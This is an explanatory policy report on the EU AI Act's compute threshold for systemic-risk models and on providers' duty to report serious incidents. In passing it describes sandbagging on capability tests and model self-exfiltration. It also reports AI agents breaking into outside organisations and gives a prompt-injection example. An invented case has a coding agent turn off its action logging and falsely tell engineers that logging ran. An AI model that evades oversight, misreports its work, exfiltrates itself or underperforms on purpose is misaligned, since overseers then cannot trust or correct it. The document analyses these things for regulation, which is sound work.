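The forecast looks accurate so far. It predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025, which suggests about 34 in the middle of 2025. Epoch AI counted 33. There is no equally detailed count for 2026, but Epoch AI's figures give a rough estimate of more than 50, which is compatible with the forecast of 77. Epoch AI also projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24.

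This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecast and the counts both come from Epoch AI's data. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, which they had also used to build it. Their database covers only notable models, so the median is more likely to underestimate the worldwide total than to overestimate it. It could still overestimate the AI Office's workload, since some of the models will never be available in the EU.

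Even the low end of the forecast would be a lot of work for the Commission. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. With 77 models, that would be about one person for every two models. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP for this reason, and because they think that many of the older models above 10^25 probably do not pose systemic risks. (Heim is an author of this study as well as the 2024 paper, so the two are not independent.)

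### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold stays the same until somebody changes it, while a relative threshold moves with the largest training run, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The median forecast for the number of new models covered rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028 under the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but stays at about 15 a year under the relative threshold. That is within the range that Erben and colleagues consider useful, the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

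A relative threshold would make planning harder. A developer could begin a training run without knowing whether the model would be covered, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold in the meantime. Developers could also try to influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose their largest runs. The regulator would need to know the sizes of training runs, which most companies keep secret. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the uncertainty for developers by publishing the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall.

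A threshold that rises with the largest training run could also end incident reporting for older models that people still use and that can still cause serious incidents. If the largest run is now about 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 10^26. Kumar and Manning cite figures from April 2025 in which only two of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP were also above 10^26. The others, including Llama 3.1 405B, would fall below the threshold, and their providers would no longer have to report serious incidents under Article 55 unless the Commission designated the models individually. Raising the fixed threshold to 10^26 would have the same effect. The Commission could avoid this by applying a higher threshold only to new models, but the number of covered models would then continue to grow.

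### Can the Commission change the number?

Under Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add to the benchmarks and indicators. Under Article 97, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

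The law firm Pinsent Masons describes Article 51(3) as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary, which follows from the word "shall". The European Commission has written that it "may" update the threshold, either by changing the number or by adding further thresholds. These readings can be reconciled, because the Commission has to act once a change is necessary, but it is the first to judge whether a change is needed.

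The article also does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change it. Better algorithms support lowering the threshold, because a model needs less compute to be dangerous, while cheaper computing supports raising it, because more developers can pass the existing one. The Commission says it aims to single out the most advanced models, which currently favours a higher threshold.

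Several governments and experts have asked for the threshold to be revised. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned of severe risks from AI, also supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. A month later its science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study by Erben and colleagues as one of six by outside experts. None of the six states the Commission's own position.

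The Commission then listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The legislators did not change the threshold when they amended the Act in July. The scientific panel does not seem to have taken up the question either. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the panel discussed on 23 November 2026, including evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but not the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act by early December.

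### What could replace compute, or add to it?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to choose them according to a policy's goals. Each of the main alternatives would produce a different list of models.

| Test | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Capable models, however the developer trained them | Models still in training, and abilities that the tests do not reveal |
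| Number of users | Widely used models, including cheap ones | Powerful models with few users |
| Training cost | Mostly the same models as compute | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Company revenue or research spending | Models from large companies, including small distilled ones | Powerful models from small or new companies |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what matters under the Act, and they would directly capture gains from distillation and better algorithms. But results can change with the wording of a question, and a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can also deliberately make a model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Combining scores from many different benchmarks would reduce these problems, but it would not give the Commission an answer before training. This is why Heim and Koessler want to use compute first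 and capability tests afterwards.

The number of users is more relevant to incident reporting than to the Act's idea of advanced capabilities. A fault in a model with 100 million users will probably harm more people than the same fault in a model with a thousand. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another Joint Research Centre study, gives bias as an example of a risk that grows with wide use. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a test of this kind, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a provider knows its user numbers only after release, and the test would miss the risk that a single user with a sufficiently powerful model could cause a disaster.

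Training cost is easy to understand but hard to define. Erben and colleagues put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at roughly $7 million, while the Commission estimates tens of millions of euros. The lower figure covers only chip rental for the final run, at a price Heim and Koessler call optimistic. A legal test based on cost would have to specify whether salaries and failed experiments also count. It would also need regular adjustment, because computing gets cheaper. If prices have continued to halve about every two years, the $7 million run of 2024 now costs about $3 million. Falling prices also weaken the argument that a fixed compute threshold spares small companies.

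A test based on revenue or research spending would protect small companies more reliably, and would address Sacks's complaint about the burden on them. California already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. A revenue test could miss a start-up that trains a very powerful model before it earns much money. A research spending test would catch more of these companies, although a large research budget may have nothing to do with AI. The Commission probably could not introduce either test by delegated act, because Article 51 classifies models, not the companies that make them. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

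## What counts as a serious incident?

Before a provider can report a serious incident, it has to recognise one. Article 3(49) of the AI Act applies the term to any incident or malfunction of an AI system that causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
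- (c) an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

A malfunction that harms nobody is therefore not a serious incident, nor is a death in which AI played no part. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined and that industry has criticised this.

The Commission explains the terms most fully in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which it published for comment in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one by early December. The draft covers the reports that providers of high-risk AI systems make under Article 73, and the Commission states in the opening section that it does not cover reports under Article 55. Both articles use the same definition, so the draft is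 still useful here, but a provider of a systemic-risk model cannot rely on it as guidance on its own duty.

### Incidents, malfunctions and causes

The Act does not define "incident". In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Examples include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The Commission does not strictly distinguish the two terms.

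These descriptions suit a system with one job, such as reading X-rays. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it is harder to tell when it has failed. If a criminal asks a model for working malware and gets it, the model has done what the user wanted. It has still malfunctioned if the provider trained it to refuse such requests, but it may not have if the provider never did. The word "incident" probably has to cover that second case too. Otherwise a provider with no safeguards would have fewer malfunctions to report than one whose safeguards sometimes fail.

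The Commission uses a "but for" test for the causal link. An incident causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. The cause can be indirect. For example, if an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, the system's error still counts as a cause of the patient's harm.

The Commission limits this to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, which would exclude harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. The limit would exclude little harm from a chatbot that anyone can use, because people constantly try to get around popular models' safeguards, and a provider can hardly call that unforeseeable.

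### The four kinds of harm

The draft guidance gives each harm a more specific meaning, sometimes borrowing from other EU laws.

| Harm | How the Commission reads it in the draft |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health | Includes life-threatening illness or injury, a stay in hospital, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and psychological illness that disrupts daily life |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Must be serious, such as a threat to life, and also irreversible, such as the permanent loss of essential records or of a substation that would take years to replace |
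| Infringement of fundamental-rights rules | Must interfere significantly with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on a large scale |
| Serious harm to property | Leaves the property unusable for its purpose, with damage above 5% of the purchase price; cultural value and effects on people's livelihoods also matter |
| Serious harm to the environment | Depends on the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage, and on the earlier condition of the area |

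The word "irreversible" in point (b) excludes many serious disruptions. If a cyberattack cut off a region's electricity for three days but left the equipment intact, the grid would recover, so the disruption would not count under point (b). It could still count under another point if, for example, a patient died when a ventilator lost power.

Point (c) has the opposite problem. It omits the word "serious", which the legislators used in the other three points, so read literally it covers every infringement, however small. One chatbot answer that broke data protection law would be enough, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users might have to report several times a day. The Commission avoids this by requiring a large-scale effect. It reasons that the duty covers only serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This is sensible,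 although a court could object that the legislators left the word out. One of the Commission's own examples of indirect harm, a single person refused a loan because of a wrong credit score, would probably fail its test of scale.

Even with the narrower reading, point (c) is hard to apply. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that a provider would first have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and then find signs of infringement in its own data.

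The 5% threshold for property damage excludes few incidents, since it is only €50 for a €1,000 laptop. The requirement that the damage make the property unusable excludes more.

### An AI system or an AI model?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of *models* to report serious incidents, but Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI *systems*. The Commission acknowledges this in the draft guidance.

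Suppose a hospital uses an app built on a systemic-risk model. The model calculates the right dose of a drug, but the app drops the decimal point when it displays the number, and a patient dies. The AI system has malfunctioned even though the model worked correctly. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is a serious incident, and Article 55(1)(c) does not clearly excuse the model's provider from reporting it. The literal reading also excludes the copying of a model's weights from a server, because the weights were only a stored file and no AI system malfunctioned.

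The European Commission deals with the problem in its 2025 guidelines by replacing the word "system" with "model". For general-purpose models, it considers a serious incident to be any incident or malfunctioning of the model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four harms. The model's provider therefore doesn't have to report the app's decimal-point error unless the model contributed to it. Events before release can count too, because the Commission treats a model's development as part of its lifecycle.

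The Commission cannot rewrite a definition through guidelines, but this reading has good support in recital 115, which refers to incidents caused by the development or use of a *model*. A court would probably accept it, since otherwise model providers' duty would depend on a definition written for others.

The substitution works less well for AI agents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that an incident involving an agent can develop over many steps, as the agent reasons, uses tools and reads from or writes to its memory. An agent may also contain models from different companies, in which case each provider could plausibly argue that another company's model caused the harm.

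### Security breaches and stolen weights

The Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not on the Act's list. In Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy of the full text, Measure 9.3 sets reporting deadlines for each kind of harm in Article 3(49), and a five-day deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach". Such breaches include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. The Code defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights or related assets, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised person, so access counts even if the intruder doesn't take a copy.

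The mismatch comes partly from the difference between safety and security. Pustozerova and colleagues write that safety protects outsiders from an AI system, while security protects the system from attackers. Article 3(49) is mainly about safety, because it lists harms to people and things outside the system. Stealing a model's weights harms the developer first, and may harm others much later or not at all.

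In its guidelines, the European Commission agrees with the Code that the duty in Article 55(1)(c) covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, including theft and self-exfiltration. It argues that these breaches may affect two other duties in the same article, to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the model against attack. It does not try to fit them into the four harms.

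Requiring providers to report the theft of a model makes sense because a thief can remove the model's safeguards, and the provider cannot update or switch off the stolen copy. If the AI Office did not know about the theft, it would be supervising a model without knowing who was using it.

The legal argument is weaker. Article 3(49) is a closed list, and security breaches are not on it. The two duties the Commission relies on are already in the Act, but neither requires a provider to report a breach. A company facing a fine can also argue that the law must state its obligations clearly. If a breach has caused none of the four harms, the narrow reading seems closer to the text. However, few providers would gain much from testing that reading in court, since they would have to explain why they kept a serious theft from their regulator.

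The Code does not fully settle the question for its signatories either. Its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions for terms from Article 3, including "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms. The deadline would still have some effect, because signatories would have to report a breach that seriously damaged property within five days instead of 15. But signatories also agree to interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance, and Measure 9.3 lists breaches and deaths as separate reasons to report. The more natural reading is therefore that the deadline applies to breaches whether or not they cause one of the four harms.

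### Near misses

A near miss, in the Code's glossary, is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to report a near miss on its own. They agree to use near misses in other ways, which Zacherl's copy sets out in four places:

- When they identify a model's systemic risks, they consider near misses involving that model and similar ones.
- If a near miss suggests that the risks from one of their models are not acceptable, they reassess their overall safety framework.
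- If a near miss seriously undermines their reasons for considering a model safe enough, they update its Model Report, the safety document that they give the AI Office when they release a model.
- When they report a serious incident, they include any connected pattern of near misses that their monitoring has found.

The AI Office can learn about a near miss indirectly, because signatories must give it access to an updated Model Report within five business days of confirming the update. But the provider decides whether the near miss is important enough to justify an update, and only has to finish that update within a "reasonable" time, so the AI Office might not hear of the event for months.

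The definition of a near miss also depends on how the dispute about breaches is resolved. If the theft of model weights is a serious incident, a failed theft is a near miss, but if it is not, even a successful theft may only be a near miss.

### Three invented cases

A man talks to a companion chatbot every night for several months. A small company has built the chatbot on another company's systemic-risk model. When he mentions suicide, the chatbot at first suggests that he seek help. In later conversations it agrees that nobody can help him and encourages him to hide his feelings from his family, and he later takes his own life.

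Death is on the Act's list, and the chatbot's behaviour is a malfunction if the provider trained the model to direct people in crisis to help. Causation is harder to establish, because he might have died anyway. Gomez and colleagues found that the "but for" question cannot be answered for psychological harm by looking at individual interactions. But signatories to the Code do not need proof, because they must also report when they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model's involvement led to a death. The months of conversation would justify that suspicion. A provider that has not signed could more easily dispute that it must report, because Article 55 contains no such wording. If the chatbot had kept urging him to get help, and nothing suggested that it had made matters worse, the provider would probably have nothing to report.

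In the second case, hackers copy a model's weights from a cloud server. The provider finds out a week later and sees no sign that anyone has run the stolen copy. Nobody has died, and no infrastructure has failed. The weights may be worth billions of euros, but the provider can still use its own copy, so the theft would probably not meet the draft guidance's test for serious harm to property. The provider has nothing to report under the text of Article 3(49) alone, but the Commission would still expect a report, and a signatory would have five days to send one.

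Small changes to the facts would change this answer. If the server also held the private conversations of a million users, the provider might have broken data protection rules on a large scale, which could fall under point (c). If someone used the stolen model in a fatal attack on a hospital, that would be a serious incident under any interpretation, but the provider might never learn that the attackers had used its model.

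In the third case, a provider uses its own model as a coding agent. To finish a task faster, the model switches off the software that records its actions. It then tells the engineers that the recording ran the whole time. One of them notices the next day that it had been off. Nothing is lost and no outsider is affected.

The model has malfunctioned, but it has caused none of the four harms. If it had permission to change the settings, this is probably not a cybersecurity breach, so neither the Act nor the Code requires an incident report. Whether it is a near miss depends on what the model was working on. With the recording off, a model running a power company's software could have caused a serious incident, but a model tidying up test code could not. A signatory might still have to update its Model Report, because the Code lists material changes in a model's "propensities" (tendencies to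 behave in certain ways) among the reasons for an update. California's law, by contrast, requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, even if no harm results.

### Should reporting require actual harm?

In the last two cases, the provider has learned something important about its model, but the AI Act's text does not require it to tell anyone. The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to harm, and the legislators chose to remove those words.

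The AI Act's final text is close to the definitions of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes these definitions. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The incident is *serious* if it leads to a death or another serious harm. An event that is only potentially harmful is an "AI hazard". The OECD's list of serious harms is nearly the same as the AI Act's, but it adds harm to communities and includes breaches of rights only if they are serious. The Commission now wants to interpret the Act as limiting breaches of rights in the same way.

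Other definitions are wider. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several and finds that most policy definitions require actual harm, while some others include events that could have caused it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts both harm and "near harm". A wide definition is easier for a database to adopt, since nobody risks a fine for leaving a case out.

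One argument for reporting earlier is that near misses can be a valuable source of learning, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, citing Wei and Heim (2026). The same fault may later cause an accident, and the regulator can warn other companies before anyone is hurt. Aviation works this way. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, defines a "serious incident" as an event with a high probability of an accident, which is almost the opposite of the term's meaning in the AI Act. Gomez and colleagues add that countries must investigate near misses under a no-blame principle.

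EU law already contains similar duties. The NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity in important sectors, requires companies to report incidents that have caused, or are capable of causing, severe disruption to their services. The AI Act defines serious incidents more narrowly, even though the most advanced models could do harm on a much larger scale.

Gomez and colleagues argue for immediate reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm. Stolen weights could meet all three conditions, because the developer sees the theft but any later attack happens on somebody else's computers. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox rather than wait for an outbreak. The comparison is not exact,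 because a smallpox patient is already ill.

Gomez and colleagues also tested their eight criteria on ten cases, including a cyber-espionage campaign, mass-produced deepfakes and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Five cases qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert. The other three, including the ricin plot, were discarded. The test is limited evidence about the AI Act, because the criteria were designed to decide which incidents need an international response, and the criticism of the Act comes mostly from comparing its text with rules in other fields. Still, the Act's text supports their main point, that a duty triggered by harm will miss dangerous events that have not yet caused any.

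**The case for waiting.** A low bar could produce far more reports than the AI Office's small evaluation unit can read, because almost any error could have led to harm under slightly different circumstances. If a model answers a million medical questions and gets 1% wrong, it is unclear whether that counts as 10,000 near misses. Sidhu and colleagues list how to separate incidents from near misses, and how to count repeated failures, as open problems. They also warn that company staff already spend a lot of time checking which of their many alerts are real.

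Reports also create legal risk. A near-miss report records that a company knew about a fault, and it could become evidence if the same fault later injures someone. Companies might therefore look less carefully for near misses or describe them vaguely. The Code includes a recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this cannot stop a court from considering the facts in the report. Aviation's no-blame principle would be hard to copy under the AI Act because the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also raised the risks of data leaks and attacks on the reporting system, which would be an obvious target because it would hold details of unfixed weaknesses in leading models.

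**Harm that builds up slowly.** A lower threshold would still not settle how to report harm that builds up gradually. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show signs of risk such as psychosis or mania. This is an ongoing condition rather than a single event, and it is usually impossible to tell how much the chatbot contributed in each case. If the condition itself triggered a report, the provider would have to report permanently, and the reports would soon become uninformative. If it did not, the AI Office might never hear about one of the most widespread risks. Gomez and colleagues suggest that providers report unusual changes in the rate or severity of harm, much as banks monitor their normal fraud losses and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, and OpenAI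 and Anthropic currently use different categories.

A low reporting threshold causes problems mostly when companies must report every near miss. A short list of rare, clearly defined events would cause far fewer. Gomez and colleagues propose three events that would trigger an immediate response even without confirmed harm: the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies could summarise other near misses in periodic reports. The third event would need a careful definition, because otherwise a textbook answer about chemistry might qualify.

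The Commission's reading of Article 55 already covers the first of these events. It may also cover part of the second, if a model that escapes its developer's control also breaks into a computer system. It would not cover the deceptive coding agent. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to give early warnings a secure legal basis, because the Commission cannot change Article 3(49) by itself.

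## What must a provider report, to whom and by when?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it does not set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter provides those details. Only signatories have agreed to follow it, but it is the most detailed guide available to other providers.

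### Finding out about an incident

Harm from a model often happens far from its provider, to a customer of another company that uses the model. Under Measure 9.1 in Zacherl's copy of the Code, signatories must therefore look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, companies that modify or build on the model, and other outsiders to report incidents to the provider or to the authorities.

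Signatories must also "consider" the example methods in Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after a model's release. They include:

- collecting feedback from users, and offering incident forms and anonymous reporting channels
- paying outsiders who find faults ("bug bounties")
- watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model
- logging and analysing the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy
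- collecting information about breaches of the provider's rules on use
- monitoring hidden chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and that users cannot see

A signatory could consider a method and decide against using it, but Measure 3.5 separately requires "appropriate" monitoring. A provider that runs its own chatbot or agent on the model must monitor the model there too. A provider that lets people download the weights cannot see what they do with their copies, so it relies much more on the news and on reports from outsiders.

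The same measure requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to an existing one. A signatory normally cannot delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This testing is more likely to uncover a weakness than an incident, but it may help explain an incident later.

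Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the provider says anything about it. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

People who suspect a provider of hiding an incident can also go to the AI Office. Under Article 89(2), companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties, and the European Commission lists incident reporting among the possible grounds. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. These channels are for suspected breaches of the law, so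 a complaint does not replace the provider's own report.

### What the report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. The first seven belong in the initial report:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. a description of the available material that shows the model's involvement
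6. what the provider has done, or intends to do, in response
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

The other two can follow later:

8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or that somebody got around
9. any patterns from the provider's monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses

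Suppose a company uses a model as a coding agent, and the agent copies customers' passwords to an attacker's server. In its first report, the model's provider might explain that the agent had read a web page just before copying the passwords. The provider might add that it has logs of the session and has blocked the page, and recommend that the AI Office warn other companies. A few weeks later, in the root cause analysis, the provider might add that its filter missed hidden instructions on the page because they were in an unusual format.

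The provider only has to report what it knows, and it must record which items are still missing. The level of detail depends on how severe the incident is. The provider must also redact anything that other EU laws prevent it from sharing.

The list has two gaps that make a report harder for the AI Office to check. Item 5 covers only a description of the evidence, so the Office has to request the logs if it wants to read them. The list also does not expressly include the date on which the provider learned of its model's involvement, although every deadline runs from that date. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is better on dates because it has separate fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company realised that it had to report.

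### Deadlines

The time allowed for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

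A provider can miss these deadlines only "in exceptional circumstances". Weekends appear to count, because Measure 9.3 uses "days", while the Code uses "business days" for other documents. If an incident has more than one of these results, the first report is effectively due by the shortest deadline. For example, a cyberattack that kills a patient would need a report within five days.

A provider has twice as long to report a death as a breach. One possible reason is that a breach may still be going on, so the authorities can do more if they hear about it quickly. It can also take longer to find out whether a model contributed to a death.

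The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. If a hospital's software fails on Monday, and the provider reads about it on Wednesday but only learns on Friday that the software used its model, the period starts on Friday. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

The wording is less clear if the provider knows that its model was involved but does not yet suspect that it caused harm. A provider might learn from a newspaper that a man who took his own life had used its chatbot, then take three weeks to read the conversations and realise that they may have contributed to his death. Read literally, Measure 9.3 would put the deadline before the provider had a reason to report. It makes more sense to count the time from when the provider knows of the involvement and has grounds for suspicion,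 but a provider could then delay the deadline by not looking at its logs.

### A worked timeline

A provider learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It files each report on the day it is due and resolves the incident on 20 April.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| 6 March | Initial report due (five days) |
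| 3 April | Intermediate report due (four weeks after the initial report) |
| 20 April | The provider resolves the incident |
| 19 June | Final report due (60 days after resolution) |

The due date for the intermediate report depends on when the provider files its first report. If it had filed on 3 March, the intermediate report would have been due by 31 March. A second intermediate report would have been due by 1 May, but the provider resolved the incident before then.

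The final report must cover all nine items. If the root cause analysis is ready sooner, the provider should include it in an earlier update, but the AI Office may have to wait until 19 June, 110 days after the provider became aware of the incident. That is a long time if other companies are using the same model and could suffer the same attack.

Measure 9.3 also does not specify when an incident is resolved. This is fairly easy to judge for a software fault that the provider has fixed, but much harder for stolen weights, because the provider may never recover them or find out who has a copy. On a strict reading, the provider would then have to send an update every four weeks indefinitely. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the provider may combine them in one set of reports, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first incident.

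Under Measure 9.4, signatories must keep documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. In the example, the provider would have to keep a final report dated 19 June for at least five years from that day. The rule covers all relevant information the provider gathered, including material left out of its reports.

### Providers that have not signed the Code

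For Meta, Alibaba and other providers outside the Code, the only deadline is "without undue delay". They may delay a report somewhat if they have a good reason, such as checking that an incident is real. How long is reasonable depends on the facts. A provider that can see an attack spreading through its customers' systems has much less reason to wait than one that is trying to find out whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

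The Commission cannot fine such a provider merely for missing the Code's five-day deadline. But it has accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply, so it would probably compare the provider's timing with the Code's deadlines. A provider that took a month to report a breach would have to explain why it needed so much longer than the Code allows.

The Code gives signatories ten days to report a death, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that had all the facts on the first day and waited until the tenth to report might still have delayed unduly under the Act. The Commission would find this hard to argue, however, after confirming a code with that deadline.

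### The Commission's template

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow Commitment 9. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), a summary of the announcement, gives the Commission's stated aim as consistent and transparent reporting. A provider that has not signed the Code could also use the form, since it has to report similar facts.

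act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by a group of law firms, remarks that one would expect a field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This suggests that the template does not have one. The draft form for high-risk systems does, and the omission could cause confusion once a provider has sent several reports about the same incident.

The Commission also says, as the Code does, that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories have to report even suspicions, so a report may turn out to be mistaken, and a serious incident can happen to a provider that has met all its duties.

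The Commission could still act on the facts in a report, for instance if a root cause analysis showed that the provider had ignored a known weakness for months. act legal compares this to data protection law, where notifying the authorities of a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will always hold in practice.

### Who receives the report, and what happens next

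The report goes to the AI Office and also to national authorities "as appropriate" under the Act, or "as applicable" under the Code. Neither text explains when national authorities should receive it. A national authority would probably be most interested when the incident involves a product it supervises, such as a medical device. Latham & Watkins recommends that companies that must also report under Article 73 align the two processes where possible.

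After receiving a report, the AI Office may request more information, evaluate the model or ask for corrective measures, and the Commission can impose fines. In October 2026, the Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The Office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

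A serious incident, like a near miss, can also require a signatory to update its Model Report, even if the incident involved another company's similar model.

The public does not normally see incident reports. Article 55(3) puts the information under the confidentiality rules in Article 78, which protect trade secrets among other things, and the Code does not require signatories to publish it. Confidentiality makes it safer for a provider to describe a weakness it has not yet fixed, but it also means other developers may not hear about a fault their own models share unless the AI Office or the provider warns them.

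The Commission can still release some information. A spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems, so outsiders can sometimes learn whether a report exists without seeing its contents. The AI Office can also share general lessons. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the Office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders, an overview of technological developments that included incidents.

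### Overlap with other EU laws

One event can trigger several duties to notify. If the breach in the worked timeline also exposed users' conversations, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would normally require the company responsible for that data to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours. If the provider also falls under the NIS2 Directive, for example because it runs a cloud service, it may have to send a national cybersecurity authority an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

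If the provider discovered everything on the morning of 1 March, it would have to send the early warning by 2 March, the other two notices by 4 March, and its AI Act report by 6 March. The data protection authority needs to know whose data leaked, the cybersecurity authority needs to know which services are at risk, and the AI Office needs to know what the model did. Much of the factual account would still be the same in each report.

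The AI Act reduces this duplication for some high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that Article 73 narrows the duty to report where laws such as NIS2 already require equivalent reports. Article 55 contains no such exception, so the provider of a systemic-risk model must still report to the AI Office even if it has already reported the incident elsewhere.

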